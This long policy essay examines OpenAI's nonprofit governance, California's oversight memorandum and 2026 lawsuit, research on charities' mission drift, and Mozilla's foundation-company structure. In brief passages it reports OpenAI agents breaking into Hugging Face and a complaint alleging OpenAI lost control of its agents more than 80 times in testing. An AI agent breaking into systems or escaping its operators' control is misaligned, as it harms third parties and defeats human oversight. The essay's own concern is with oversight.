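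| 17 | At least one public report a year on the company's progress towards the mission | What the report must measure |
| 18 | Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff quarterly or more often | Nobody from the SSC has to attend |
| 19 | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | The attorney general gets notice but no veto |
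| 20 | The nonprofit pays for experts who help the attorney general review those transactions | Experts who check safety decisions |
| 21 | Directors who serve on both boards take annual training in their separate duties | The company's chief compliance officer helps to provide it |
| 24 and 27 | A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement lasts until both sides end it in writing | A set penalty for breaking it |

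These terms do far more to protect the nonprofit's control than to help the attorneys general monitor how the nonprofit uses it. If OpenAI wanted to sell the company, Bonta's office would have at least three weeks to review the sale after receiving a complete notice, and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But if the SSC approved a model after a superficial review, the office might learn about it months later from the company's own executives, or not at all. Not For Private Gain therefore urged both attorneys general to require records, made at the time, of how the committee reaches important safety decisions.

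A court can order OpenAI to comply with the memorandum and punish it for disobeying, which makes the lack of a set penalty less serious. California's agreement not to object also depends on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete. If that information turned out to be false, Bonta could argue that his consent no longer held, although a court would be reluctant to reverse a restructuring after investors had traded shares for years. The memorandum's indefinite duration is a strength, but a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end it, and it does not require them to consult the public first.

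The financial terms may make the nonprofit less cautious. Besides its shares, it received a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which takes average growth of nearly 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed when caution might serve the public better, and that this could bias the SSC. The directors would not receive the shares themselves, so the pressure is weaker than if they owned stock, but a charity that wants to fund more good work still has a reason to want a higher share price.

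CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported early objections that the deal was full of holes, while Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* emphasised that the regulators had let OpenAI abolish its caps on investors' profits. Not For Private Gain concluded that the restructuring contradicted the charitable mission but was substantially better than OpenAI's first plan. In its view, the attorneys general now had less to oversee because the nonprofit no longer managed the business, but the regular meetings and specific promises might lead to closer oversight in practice.

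### California sues, but not under charity law

Attorneys general gave OpenAI much more attention in 2026. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that 42 of them were investigating its user safety, data practices and protection of children. Florida sued the company and Altman that month, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT deceptively (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, 15 Republican attorneys general told Altman to preserve the company's records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*).

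Both states that had approved the restructuring served subpoenas. California opened a formal investigation in August and served one on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware had served one by early November (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

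On 16 November Bonta sued both the OpenAI nonprofit and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that they knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about their precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

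Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

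The complaint's cover cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger a community. Bonta could have used either law against an AI company with no nonprofit. The complaint names the charity as a defendant but no individual director, although it allows for up to 100 unidentified defendants.

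Claims over a nuisance or a misleading statement are more practical because Bonta can concentrate on what OpenAI did. To win on fiduciary duty, he would need to show what the nonprofit's directors knew and why they did so little, and then overcome the courts' deference to their judgment. The suit is therefore weak evidence that anyone can enforce a charity director's duty to oversee a company.

California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total may depend on how the court counts violations. If the court counted only 80 incidents, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, since a judge could punish OpenAI for violating the order.

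The case has barely begun, and its allegations remain unproven. On 22 November Bonta was still introducing the lawsuit to readers of his newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

If Bonta's allegations are true, the October 2025 agreement did not reliably get California the information it was promised. OpenAI had agreed to regular meetings and timely information about its operations, but less than a year later Bonta was relying on subpoenas, and by his account even those produced very little. An attorney general with a legal right to information can face the same difficulty as a part-time board, because the company knows what happened and decides what to hand over. Unlike the board, the attorney general can ask a judge to force the company to hand over the information.

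### Musk's attempt at private enforcement

*Musk v. Altman* tested whether a rich and determined individual could oversee a nonprofit in place of an attorney general. Musk had a better claim to be heard than most people because he helped found OpenAI and gave it money, but he also had an obvious interest of his own as the owner of a competing AI business.

Musk's lawyers had named Bonta, California's attorney general, in the suit against OpenAI. In early 2025 Bonta asked the court to remove him, arguing that the Constitution protected him from such a claim in federal court and that the complaint made no valid case against him, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). That April his office declined to join Musk's side because it did not see how the suit served the state's public interest, Mathew (2025) reported in *California attorney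 general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*.

After the restructuring, Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with "a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The complaint about haste is hard to accept because Delaware's review alone lasted more than a year. Musk lost at trial in 2026.

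The verdict settled Musk's claims but did not decide whether the nonprofit's directors had generally done their duty, and it left the attorneys general free to bring their own cases. The memorandum also expressly preserves California's rights in other litigation. The result is discouraging for private enforcement, because very few donors could pay for a case like this, and Musk, who could pay and had strong reasons to pursue it, still failed to reverse the restructuring.

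The suit forced the disclosure of much of the evidence about the 2023 board. A private plaintiff may therefore help public enforcers even if the suit fails, but a charity can't rely on a dispute between its founders to bring such evidence out.

### Late, and dependent on a few officials

The main reason for optimism is OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control but kept it after two attorneys general objected. Former employees, charities and Musk also opposed the plan, so the officials were not solely responsible for the outcome. But they were the only opponents with a general duty to protect the charity's assets, and OpenAI needed assurance that they would not sue. The nonprofit's own board seems unlikely to have obtained the same concessions from a chief executive it had failed to dismiss.

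Enforcement also came late. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025) says Bonta's investigation began about a year and a half earlier, which would be the spring of 2024. That was several months after the directors lost their fight with Altman and about five years after OpenAI created its capped-profit business. Neither office seems to have intervened publicly while the board was struggling in 2023.

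This timing is probably typical. When a company restructures, it has to ask the state for something, so an attorney general can demand changes without proving that anyone broke the law. But when a board simply neglects its duties, the state has to discover the problem, find staff to pursue it and prove its case, and by then the harm may have happened.

The attorneys general also have interests of their own. Humanity may be the beneficiary, but voters in California and Delaware elect the attorneys general who represent it. The first clause of California's memorandum concerns keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the opening recitals mention jobs and tax revenue. A move out of California requires the same 21 days' notice as a change to the mission. State politics can make an attorney general more lenient, but it can also make one more active, as in 2002, when Pennsylvania's attorney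 general went to court to stop the trust that controls Hershey from selling the chocolate company. Still, local voters' interests will not always match those of people elsewhere who would bear the risks of a dangerous model.

Successors to Bonta and Jennings may also care less about AI. The memorandum would bind OpenAI under any attorney general, but enforcing it depends on officials who attend the meetings, understand the answers and are willing to sue. Enforcement would depend less on one official's interest in AI if clause 20 were extended so that the nonprofit also paid for independent experts on safety decisions, which it could easily afford.

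## Does a charity's mission give way as its business grows?

An attorney general can object when a charity formally changes its purpose, but has much less basis for objecting when the charity keeps its stated purpose and stops following it. This gradual shift in an organisation's decisions, usually towards what brings in money, is called mission drift. A part-time board can easily miss it because each step may be small and have a respectable reason.

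### Telling drift from a change of means

A charity that gives 1,000 free reading lessons a year might start selling lessons to richer families to raise money. Five years later, it might sell 10,000 lessons a year. If it also gives 1,500 free ones, the business has helped the mission, even though free lessons have fallen from 100% to 13% of its teaching. If it gives only 600 free lessons and could afford more, the mission has drifted.

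The share of effort that goes into the business is therefore a poor test. A better test is to compare what the organisation achieves for the purpose it had before the business grew with what it could achieve. Decisions in which money and purpose conflict are the most informative, because a choice that serves both does not show which comes first. A change of means passes the test if the leaders can say beforehand what result would show that it had failed, and would reverse it after seeing that result even if the business was thriving.

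Few researchers have measured mission drift directly. Ma, Jing and Han compare the wording of nonprofits' missions and activities by computer in *Predicting Mission Alignment and Preventing Mission Drift*. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. The method can cover thousands of charities, but a charity can improve its score by rewriting its mission. Suppose the key words of a mission are "safe", "AI" and "humanity", and those of the activities are "AI", "humanity" and "products". In a simple version that counts words, the similarity is 2/(√3 × √3), or 0.67. If the charity deletes "safe" from its mission, the similarity rises to 2/(√2 × √3), or 0.82, although its work has not changed.

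### How commercial pressure works

The most direct pressure comes from whoever supplies the money. Tremblay-Boire (2014) applies resource dependence theory, which holds that organisations adapt to those who control what they need to survive, and will change even their goals if they have to. On this theory, boards should expect mission drift. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, a conceptual paper, identifies heavy dependence on one provider as a particular danger. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long depended on search revenue, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computing power in 2023. Having many customers gives each less leverage, but offers little protection if they all want the same thing, such as faster releases.

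A charity with a growing business also needs people who can run that business, and they bring contacts and habits from commerce. Koch (2014) proposes that a nonprofit's social networks influence later changes in the activities and beneficiaries its mission statement mentions. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) announced five senior appointments to OpenAI's nonprofit, three of them people who had worked at the company. One of them, the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, now runs the nonprofit's grants for AI resilience. All three know the technology well, but they also spent years measuring their own success partly by the company's growth. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the health grants, came from outside OpenAI. His previous employer, Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that has sometimes clashed with OpenAI's vision, according to Fortune (2026).

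Even managers with no commercial background tend to concentrate on what gets measured. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong reward for one measurable task can draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. A product manager at an AI company knows within days how many subscribers a launch brought in, but may never learn whether another month of testing would have prevented a serious accident.

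Shares give staff a personal reason to favour growth. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a cautious decision cut the company's value by 10%. OpenAI's staff had such a reason to oppose the board in November 2023. They may still have acted in good faith, because people can easily believe that what benefits them financially is also good for the world.

### Charities that went into business

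In *The Pitfalls of Profits*, Weisbrod (2004) urged charities to get out of commercial ventures and wanted tax changes that would bring them more donations. He considered a charity commercialised to the extent that it relies on income other than donations and grants. He called the danger of such income conflicting with the mission "omnipresent", though he did not think it always did. One of his examples was the YMCA, which had opened fitness centres in affluent neighbourhoods, where people can usually afford a private gym.

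*Mission-Driven Social Enterprise* (Anderson, 2005) also describes the American Medical Association's 1997 licensing agreement with the appliance maker Sunbeam. The association paid over $11 million in legal settlements over the deal and lost members and executives. The damage was easy to see because the association had lent its name publicly. An AI company that gradually made its safety reviews less demanding would attract much less attention.

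Weisbrod picked his cases to support an argument, so they cannot show how often commerce harms a mission. T.J. Zak, who ran an organisation promoting social enterprise in Pittsburgh, defended the appropriate use of business by charities in *Weisbrod Redux*, an exchange in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Broader studies also disagree. *Social Enterprises Linked to Poor Performance in Nonprofits* (McCambridge, 2010) reported Pace University research which found that nonprofits with businesses tended to underserve the people they were meant to help. *Should nonprofits seek profits?* found that charities often exaggerated the likely returns from a business and overlooked the difference between revenue and profit. Its main concern was that ventures distract managers from the mission.

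In a more hopeful result from Canada, charities learned over time to connect their commercial activities more closely with their social goals. Worth's *How Non-Profits Can Use Business as a Force for Good* presents the researchers' own account of the study, which covered 14 years of applications to Enterprising NonProfits, a funder of charities that wanted to start selling services. The finding is direct evidence that commercial income need not displace a mission, although applicants had a reason to describe their plans in terms the funder would like.

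These studies mostly concern charities that run a business as a sideline, and often a struggling one. OpenAI has nearly the opposite problem, because its business has grown so large that the charity depends on it almost completely. Weisbrod's remedy would not have worked at OpenAI, because frontier models cost billions of dollars to develop and its nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024.

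### What happened when hospitals became for-profit

Hospitals provide better evidence, because charities and for-profit companies sell the same service and researchers can compare what happens to their patients. Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) examines a change in California's hospital funding that made many poor patients profitable to treat. Nonprofit hospitals responded to the money as strongly as for-profit ones did. Both took profitable patients from public hospitals and added much of the extra revenue to their financial assets. The state created the incentive, not the hospitals, so this is fairly strong evidence of how nonprofit managers react to money.

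Some hospitals have gone further and become for-profit. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 US hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. Death rates among Medicare patients changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the share of patients who were poor did not fall at the converted hospitals.

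An earlier study by Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan (2002), however, found that patients' death rates rose in the first year or two after a conversion, while profits went up and staffing went down. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. The two studies cover different periods. Hospitals that convert are also often in financial trouble beforehand, so it is hard to know how they would have fared had they stayed charities.

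Joynt and colleagues' results may mean that the new owners respected the old mission or, as Duggan's findings suggest, that nonprofit hospitals already behaved so much like businesses that changing their legal form made little difference. In the second case, mission drift came before the conversions, and a regulator who looked only at the conversions would have missed it.

Courts have sometimes looked at whether a charity kept control of a business rather than at how the charity acted. St. David's, a Texas hospital charity whose case Anderson also mentions, lost its tax exemption after it formed a partnership with a for-profit hospital company. In 2003 an appeals court held that the exemption depended on whether the charity had given up control of the partnership, and a jury later decided in the charity's favour. Control is easier to prove in court than good priorities, but a charity with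 all the votes it needs can still make the same decisions its business partner would have made.

### OpenAI's two mission statements

In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It added that it aimed to deploy the technology responsibly and to distribute the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. In its return for 2024, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence, which says the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and omits the word "safely", the phrase about financial return and the aim of even distribution.

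The change is less dramatic than it looks. Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring, so the wording describes the reorganised OpenAI and is not evidence of a decision made in 2024. The short version is also almost identical to a sentence in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, although the Charter went on to make detailed promises about safety and conflicts of interest. The 2024 return still mentions safety several times in its description of the nonprofit's work.

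The 2024 return also shows signs of careless editing. The 2023 return mentions a programme called OpenAI Scholars and calls the nonprofit the governing body for all of OpenAI. In the 2024 return these became "OpenAI Foundation Scholars" and "the governing body for all of OpenAI Foundation", which would mean that the charity governs itself. Somebody apparently replaced the old name throughout without checking the result, so the missing adverb may not mean much.

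The deletion is therefore weak evidence of drift, and it arguably made the tax return more accurate. OpenAI had been taking investors' money since 2019, and its business had long been constrained by a need for financial return. If the mission did give way, it probably did so before the wording changed. But a shorter mission is harder to break, because a director who objects to a rushed release or a deal that favours investors has fewer specific words to cite. The agreements with the attorneys general matter more here than the tax return, because they require notice before the mission itself changes.

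### Conduct that would count as drift

Decisions are better evidence than mission statements. The table gives some that would help to distinguish drift from a change of means at OpenAI.

| Decision | What would suggest drift | What would fit the mission |
|---|---|---|
| How long to test a model | Tests get shorter whenever a competitor is about to launch | Tests get shorter because new methods find the same faults sooner |
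| What to do if a safer rival is close to AGI | OpenAI keeps competing | OpenAI stops competing and helps the rival, as the 2018 Charter promised |
| How to divide profits | Investors gain at the public's expense, without a clear need | The public can expect to receive more than before |
| Where to give grants | Money goes mainly to causes that help the company's sales or image | Some money goes to work that could embarrass the company, such as independent tests of its models |

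The division of profits is the clearest case so far. Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. It gave up that right for a 26% stake. Suppose the caps had added up to $500 billion, an invented figure. If OpenAI made $2 trillion in profit, the nonprofit would have received $1.5 trillion under the old rules but would now receive $520 billion. If OpenAI made $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received very little under the old rules but would now receive $104 billion.

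The exchange leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but much worse off if AI becomes so profitable that a few investors could own a large part of the economy, which is the possibility the caps existed for. OpenAI can defend the change as necessary to raise capital, but its defence would be more convincing if the nonprofit named a result that would lead it to bring the caps back. The aim of distributing benefits evenly disappeared from the tax return soon after the caps did. That deletion is more closely connected to what OpenAI did than the loss of "safely" is.

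The company's charitable spending is harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that the company would help operators of essential US services defend themselves, partly by giving them AI tools. The pledge came weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Better cyberdefence serves the mission, but the programme also introduces important customers to OpenAI's products and may improve its reputation. Because the pledge serves both the mission and the business, it is poor evidence of whether one is giving way to the other.

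The nonprofit has also changed its account of what its mission requires. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team thought success depended mainly on solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He still considers alignment critical, but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle", alongside public infrastructure, independent research and cooperation across the industry. This is a reasonable change of means, since a well-aligned model can still put people out of work or help a criminal. It would start to look like mission drift if the nonprofit used its wider programme to justify expecting less of the company's own safety work.

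### From $14.7 million to $167 billion

At the end of 2024, the nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million. A year later, it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, which made it the largest US charity by estimated assets, according to the New York Times report in Slashdot. Part of this increase is due to accounting. The nonprofit already had an interest in OpenAI's businesses in 2024, but it evidently recorded that interest at less than about $733,000, because its return for that year reports no category of private investments worth 5% or more of its assets.

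The OpenAI nonprofit's grants rose from $7.6 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of its assets at the end of the year. Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets annually, which would have been around $8.4 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that the nonprofit is a public charity and has no such obligation. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, told the newspaper that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money". The comparison with private foundations is a little harsh, because the nonprofit had held its new stake for only two months and could not easily sell shares in a private company.

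Of the $41 million the nonprofit gave out in 2025, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). The nonprofit's 2024 return mentioned several grants for research on alignment and safety, but it seems to have spent very little on that research in 2025, the year its wealth grew ten-thousandfold.

It became much more ambitious in 2026. In March, Taylor said that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, as a start on an earlier pledge of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. The larger pledge is about 15% of the holding and has no published timetable. The main announcements since then have been:

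- More than $100 million for Alzheimer's research at six institutions, described by Trefethen (2026), in *AI for Alzheimer’s*.
- $250 million for research on "economic futures", according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*.
- More than $130 million for AI resilience, which Zaremba said the nonprofit was finalising. This covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.
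- $50 million for 163 community, arts and journalism organisations, announced in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

By early December the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. AI resilience makes up about a quarter of the four programmes listed above, and model safety is only part of that. Most of the money goes to causes that few people would object to and that put no pressure on OpenAI. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the whole operation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program".

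### How the same shares can fund a mission and bias its guardians

Taylor presents the link between the company's success and the charity's wealth as an advantage. In a post quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he wrote that when OpenAI does well, the nonprofit's stake is worth more and the nonprofit can do more good with it. This is true, but the people who decide how to spend the money also have to decide when the company should slow down.

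Suppose the directors are considering a delay that would lower the company's value by 2%. The nonprofit's holding would lose about $3.3 billion, more than three times what it planned to give away in a year. A director who cares about Alzheimer's research might vote against the delay because of that loss alone. The usual safeguards against conflicts of interest would not help, because the director gains nothing personally and may sincerely believe that the research will save more lives than the delay would.

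The nonprofit's modest spending weakens this argument. If the holding lost half its value, it would still be worth over $80 billion, enough to give away $1 billion a year for 80 years. At that rate, a 2% fall would not stop any grants. The share price becomes a serious constraint only if the nonprofit plans to spend much more, so it needs to take more care to keep budget concerns out of its safety decisions as its giving grows.

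California dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Their charitable wealth went to new, independently run institutions such as the California Endowment. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's restructuring abandoned this model. But the new institutions had money to give away and did not govern the insurers. Copying the arrangement at OpenAI would have removed the bias by giving up the nonprofit's control, which OpenAI's critics were trying to save.

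EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that opposed the restructuring, wants the nonprofit to diversify its assets in case AI companies lose value. Selling shares would also make the nonprofit's directors less dependent on one company's share price, but a smaller stake would do less to protect the nonprofit's control. Alternatively, the nonprofit could hand grantmaking to a separate charity with its own board and a fixed annual budget. The directors who oversee the company would then have no grants of their own to protect when they voted on a delay.

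## How has the Mozilla Foundation overseen the Mozilla Corporation?

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, took a step towards that kind of separation in June 2026. A new nonprofit, Mozilla.org, took over its companies from the Mozilla Foundation, leaving the Foundation to concentrate on grants. By then the Foundation had owned a large technology business for almost 21 years, and for much of that time it did not pay its outside directors. Few other charities have had an arrangement so similar to OpenAI's for so long.

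### Why a charity set up a taxable company

Firefox began earning substantial money soon after its release in 2004, because search engines paid for a place in the browser. According to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*, US law limits the kinds and amounts of revenue a nonprofit can have. In August 2005 the Foundation therefore moved the business into a wholly owned company not bound by those rules. The company would not go public, and nobody else could buy a stake in it.

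The Foundation also kept the trademarks and other intellectual property, which it licensed to the Corporation. It continued to decide who could add code to Firefox. This gave the Foundation power beyond its shares, because the Corporation could have lost the right to use the Firefox name if it defied the Foundation. OpenAI's nonprofit had less of this kind of power in 2023, when Microsoft had rights to most of OpenAI's technology.

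### Who sits on the boards

The Foundation was the Corporation's only shareholder and could choose the company's whole board. The Foundation's own directors, like those of most charities, chose their successors. Mozilla said in 2018 that the two organisations had separate boards, but Mitchell Baker, who had chaired the Foundation since its early days, was also the Corporation's chief executive from 2020 to February 2024. Foundation directors unhappy with how she ran the company would have had to confront their own chair.

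The chain of control is now longer. According to Mozilla, Mozilla.org owns the companies and trademarks, sets strategy and allocates money, while the Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's directors. The current lists of directors for the Foundation, Mozilla.org and the Corporation overlap as follows:

| Organisation | Directors | Overlap with the other boards |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation | 6 | Five also sit on Mozilla.org's board and one on the Corporation's |
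| Mozilla.org | 9 | Five also sit on the Foundation's board and two on the Corporation's |
| Mozilla Corporation | 6 | Two also sit on Mozilla.org's board and one on the Foundation's |

The company's board is therefore much more separate from the nonprofits' boards than at OpenAI, where the two boards overlap almost completely. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla.org, is the only person on both the Foundation's board and the Corporation's. He helps oversee the company and also sits on the board that appoints most of his own supervisors. These roles make him a useful source of information for part-time directors, but the directors may come to rely on him too much.

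Mozilla.org also has full-time executives to coordinate the whole group, while OpenAI's nonprofit has been slow to hire people for that role. Two of Mozilla's executives, Amy Keating and Raffi Krikorian, joined the Foundation's board in 2023 and later moved into management, so they presumably know the organisation well. But if outside directors can expect to become executives, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the president.

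The Corporation's pay committee has a similar weakness. Its chair, Laura Chambers, was the company's chief executive until Anthony Enzor-DeMeo succeeded her. Few people know the job better, but as a former chief executive she may also favor generous pay for it.

### From unpaid to paid directors

The Foundation paid its outside directors nothing from 2014 to 2021, according to the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation*. From 2015 to 2017, one of them, Bob Lisbonne, received between $92,000 and $96,000 a year from the for-profit side. The Foundation began paying fees in 2022, when most directors received $12,500. In 2023 it paid $40,000 to two who served the full year, and in 2024 it paid eight outside directors between about $37,000 and $79,000 each.

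Those eight fees totaled $409,997, about 1% of the Foundation's spending that year. The Foundation paid them itself, and its return lists no payments from related companies. At OpenAI that year, related companies paid the fees and the nonprofit paid none.

Events since 2022 are weak evidence on whether fees improve oversight. Baker's pay peaked that year, and she gave up the chief executive's job early in 2024. The fees may have had nothing to do with either change, because the Foundation also replaced several directors and adopted a new strategy in the same period.

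### Income, users and the chief executive's pay

Most of Mozilla's money comes from search engines, above all Google. The Mozilla Foundation's accounts for 2023 show $494.9 million in royalties, mainly from search deals, and $64.8 million from subscriptions and advertising. Excluding donations and investment returns, royalties supplied 88% of revenue, up from 87% in 2022. Mozilla had been trying to diversify, but revenue from subscriptions and advertising fell by 14% that year, faster than royalties did.

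These accounts combine the charity and its companies, which makes their finances hard to tell apart, according to thelibre.news' *Behind Mozilla's finances*. An outsider can see whether the group is solvent but not how well the Corporation performs for its owner.

Baker's pay is easier to follow, because the Foundation had to report what related companies paid its chair. The royalty figures in the table come from the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014* and its accounts for 2022 and 2023.

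| Year | Baker's position | Baker's pay from related companies | Royalties and layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Chair | $994,000 | $323 million in royalties |
| 2018 | Chair | $2.46 million | |
| 2020 | Chair and chief executive | $2.70 million | About 70 jobs cut in January and 250 in August |
| 2021 | Chair and chief executive | $5.59 million | $528 million in royalties |
| 2022 | Chair and chief executive | $6.90 million | $510 million in royalties |
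| 2023 | Chair and chief executive | $6.22 million | $495 million in royalties |
| 2024 | Chair; chief executive until February | $6.10 million | About 60 Corporation jobs cut in February; the Foundation cut 30% of its staff in November |

Firefox lost most of its market share over a similar period. Its share peaked near 30% in 2009 and has recently been between 2.5% and 6%, depending on the measure, according to Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*. Cubbins (2026), in *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam*, reported that Firefox's share of desktop browsing rose by about a third in the year to November 2026, from 4.26% to 5.64%.

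Critics have long complained that pay for Mozilla's leaders kept rising while Firefox lost users. Baker replied that her pay had been about 80% below the market rate, and that this was too much to ask of people and their families. Mozilla does compete with some of the richest companies in the world for executives, and it cannot offer them shares.

How far this justifies her later pay depends on which year's salary she meant. If she meant the roughly $1 million of the mid-2010s, the market rate would have been about $5 million, which her pay passed in 2021. If she meant the $2.46 million of 2018, the market rate would have been about $12.3 million, and her pay never came close to that. Market rates also change, and part of the increase in her pay reflects her move from chair to chief executive.

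That move cannot explain Baker's later pay, which rose by 23% in 2022 while royalties fell by 3%. In 2024 she was chief executive for only a few weeks but received almost as much as in 2023. Some of this may have been a bonus for earlier work. But her pay would probably have been different if the board had tied it closely to either users or revenue, and the Foundation, as sole owner, could have insisted that the board do so.

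### Living on Google's money

Mozilla says it was founded to challenge a technology monopoly. Most of its funding comes from Google, which a US court found in 2024 had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's finance chief, testified in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of this came from the Google deal. By those figures, Google supplied roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue.

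This has put Mozilla in the awkward position of defending Google's right to pay it. *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in August that the US Justice Department had asked an appeals court to ban Google's payments for default placement, a ban the trial judge had refused to impose. Mozilla said that losing the money could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" (MediaPost, *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns*, 2026).

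Mozilla has a financial interest in its argument, but the argument could still be right. Firefox runs on Mozilla's own engine, the software that turns a page's code into what people see, and nearly every other major browser uses an engine controlled by Google or Apple. If Mozilla shut down its engine, a ruling meant to weaken Google in search might strengthen it in browsers. Mozilla's position here serves both its finances and its mission, so the episode is weak evidence that it has put money ahead of the mission.

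After two decades, Mozilla still depended heavily on one customer, Google. The Corporation had switched once, making Yahoo the default search engine in the United States in 2014, but it ended that deal in 2017 and went back to Google. Although the switch showed that Mozilla could leave Google, it didn't show that Mozilla could operate without search revenue.

Mozilla's clearest protection is its savings. The group's net assets grew from $843 million at the end of 2020 to $1.34 billion at the end of 2023, and Mozilla now reports reserves of about $1.4 billion and no debt. It planned to spend about $650 million in 2026. If its income normally matches its spending and three-quarters of that income disappeared, the gap would be about $490 million a year, and the reserves would last nearly three years without any cuts.

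The Foundation owns the Corporation, so its board probably deserves some of the credit for the decision not to spend this money. The board's role in the Google contracts is much less clear. It is not publicly known whether it set a limit on how much of the group's income could come from Google, or voted on whether to renew the deal.

The Foundation also had a financial stake in the Corporation's reliance on Google. According to Mozilla, the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla companies in 2023, compared with $7.8 million in donations and grants. A director who wanted the Corporation to rely less on Google would have put the Foundation's own programmes at risk.

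### Into advertising

Advertising is an obvious way to earn money from a browser without Google, but most online advertising depends on tracking people, which Mozilla has campaigned against. The Corporation therefore looked for advertising that tracks people less. In June 2024 it bought Anonym, a company that uses encryption and statistical noise to measure advertisements' effectiveness without exposing individuals' data.

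Anonym's founders came from Facebook's advertising business. Brad Smallwood, who led Facebook's measurement and data targeting strategy from 2008 to 2021, is now Mozilla's chief business officer. The head of Firefox, Ajit Varma, previously worked on making money from WhatsApp. People who built a tracking system may be the best qualified to replace it, but they also bring the habits of a company that Mozilla used to criticise.

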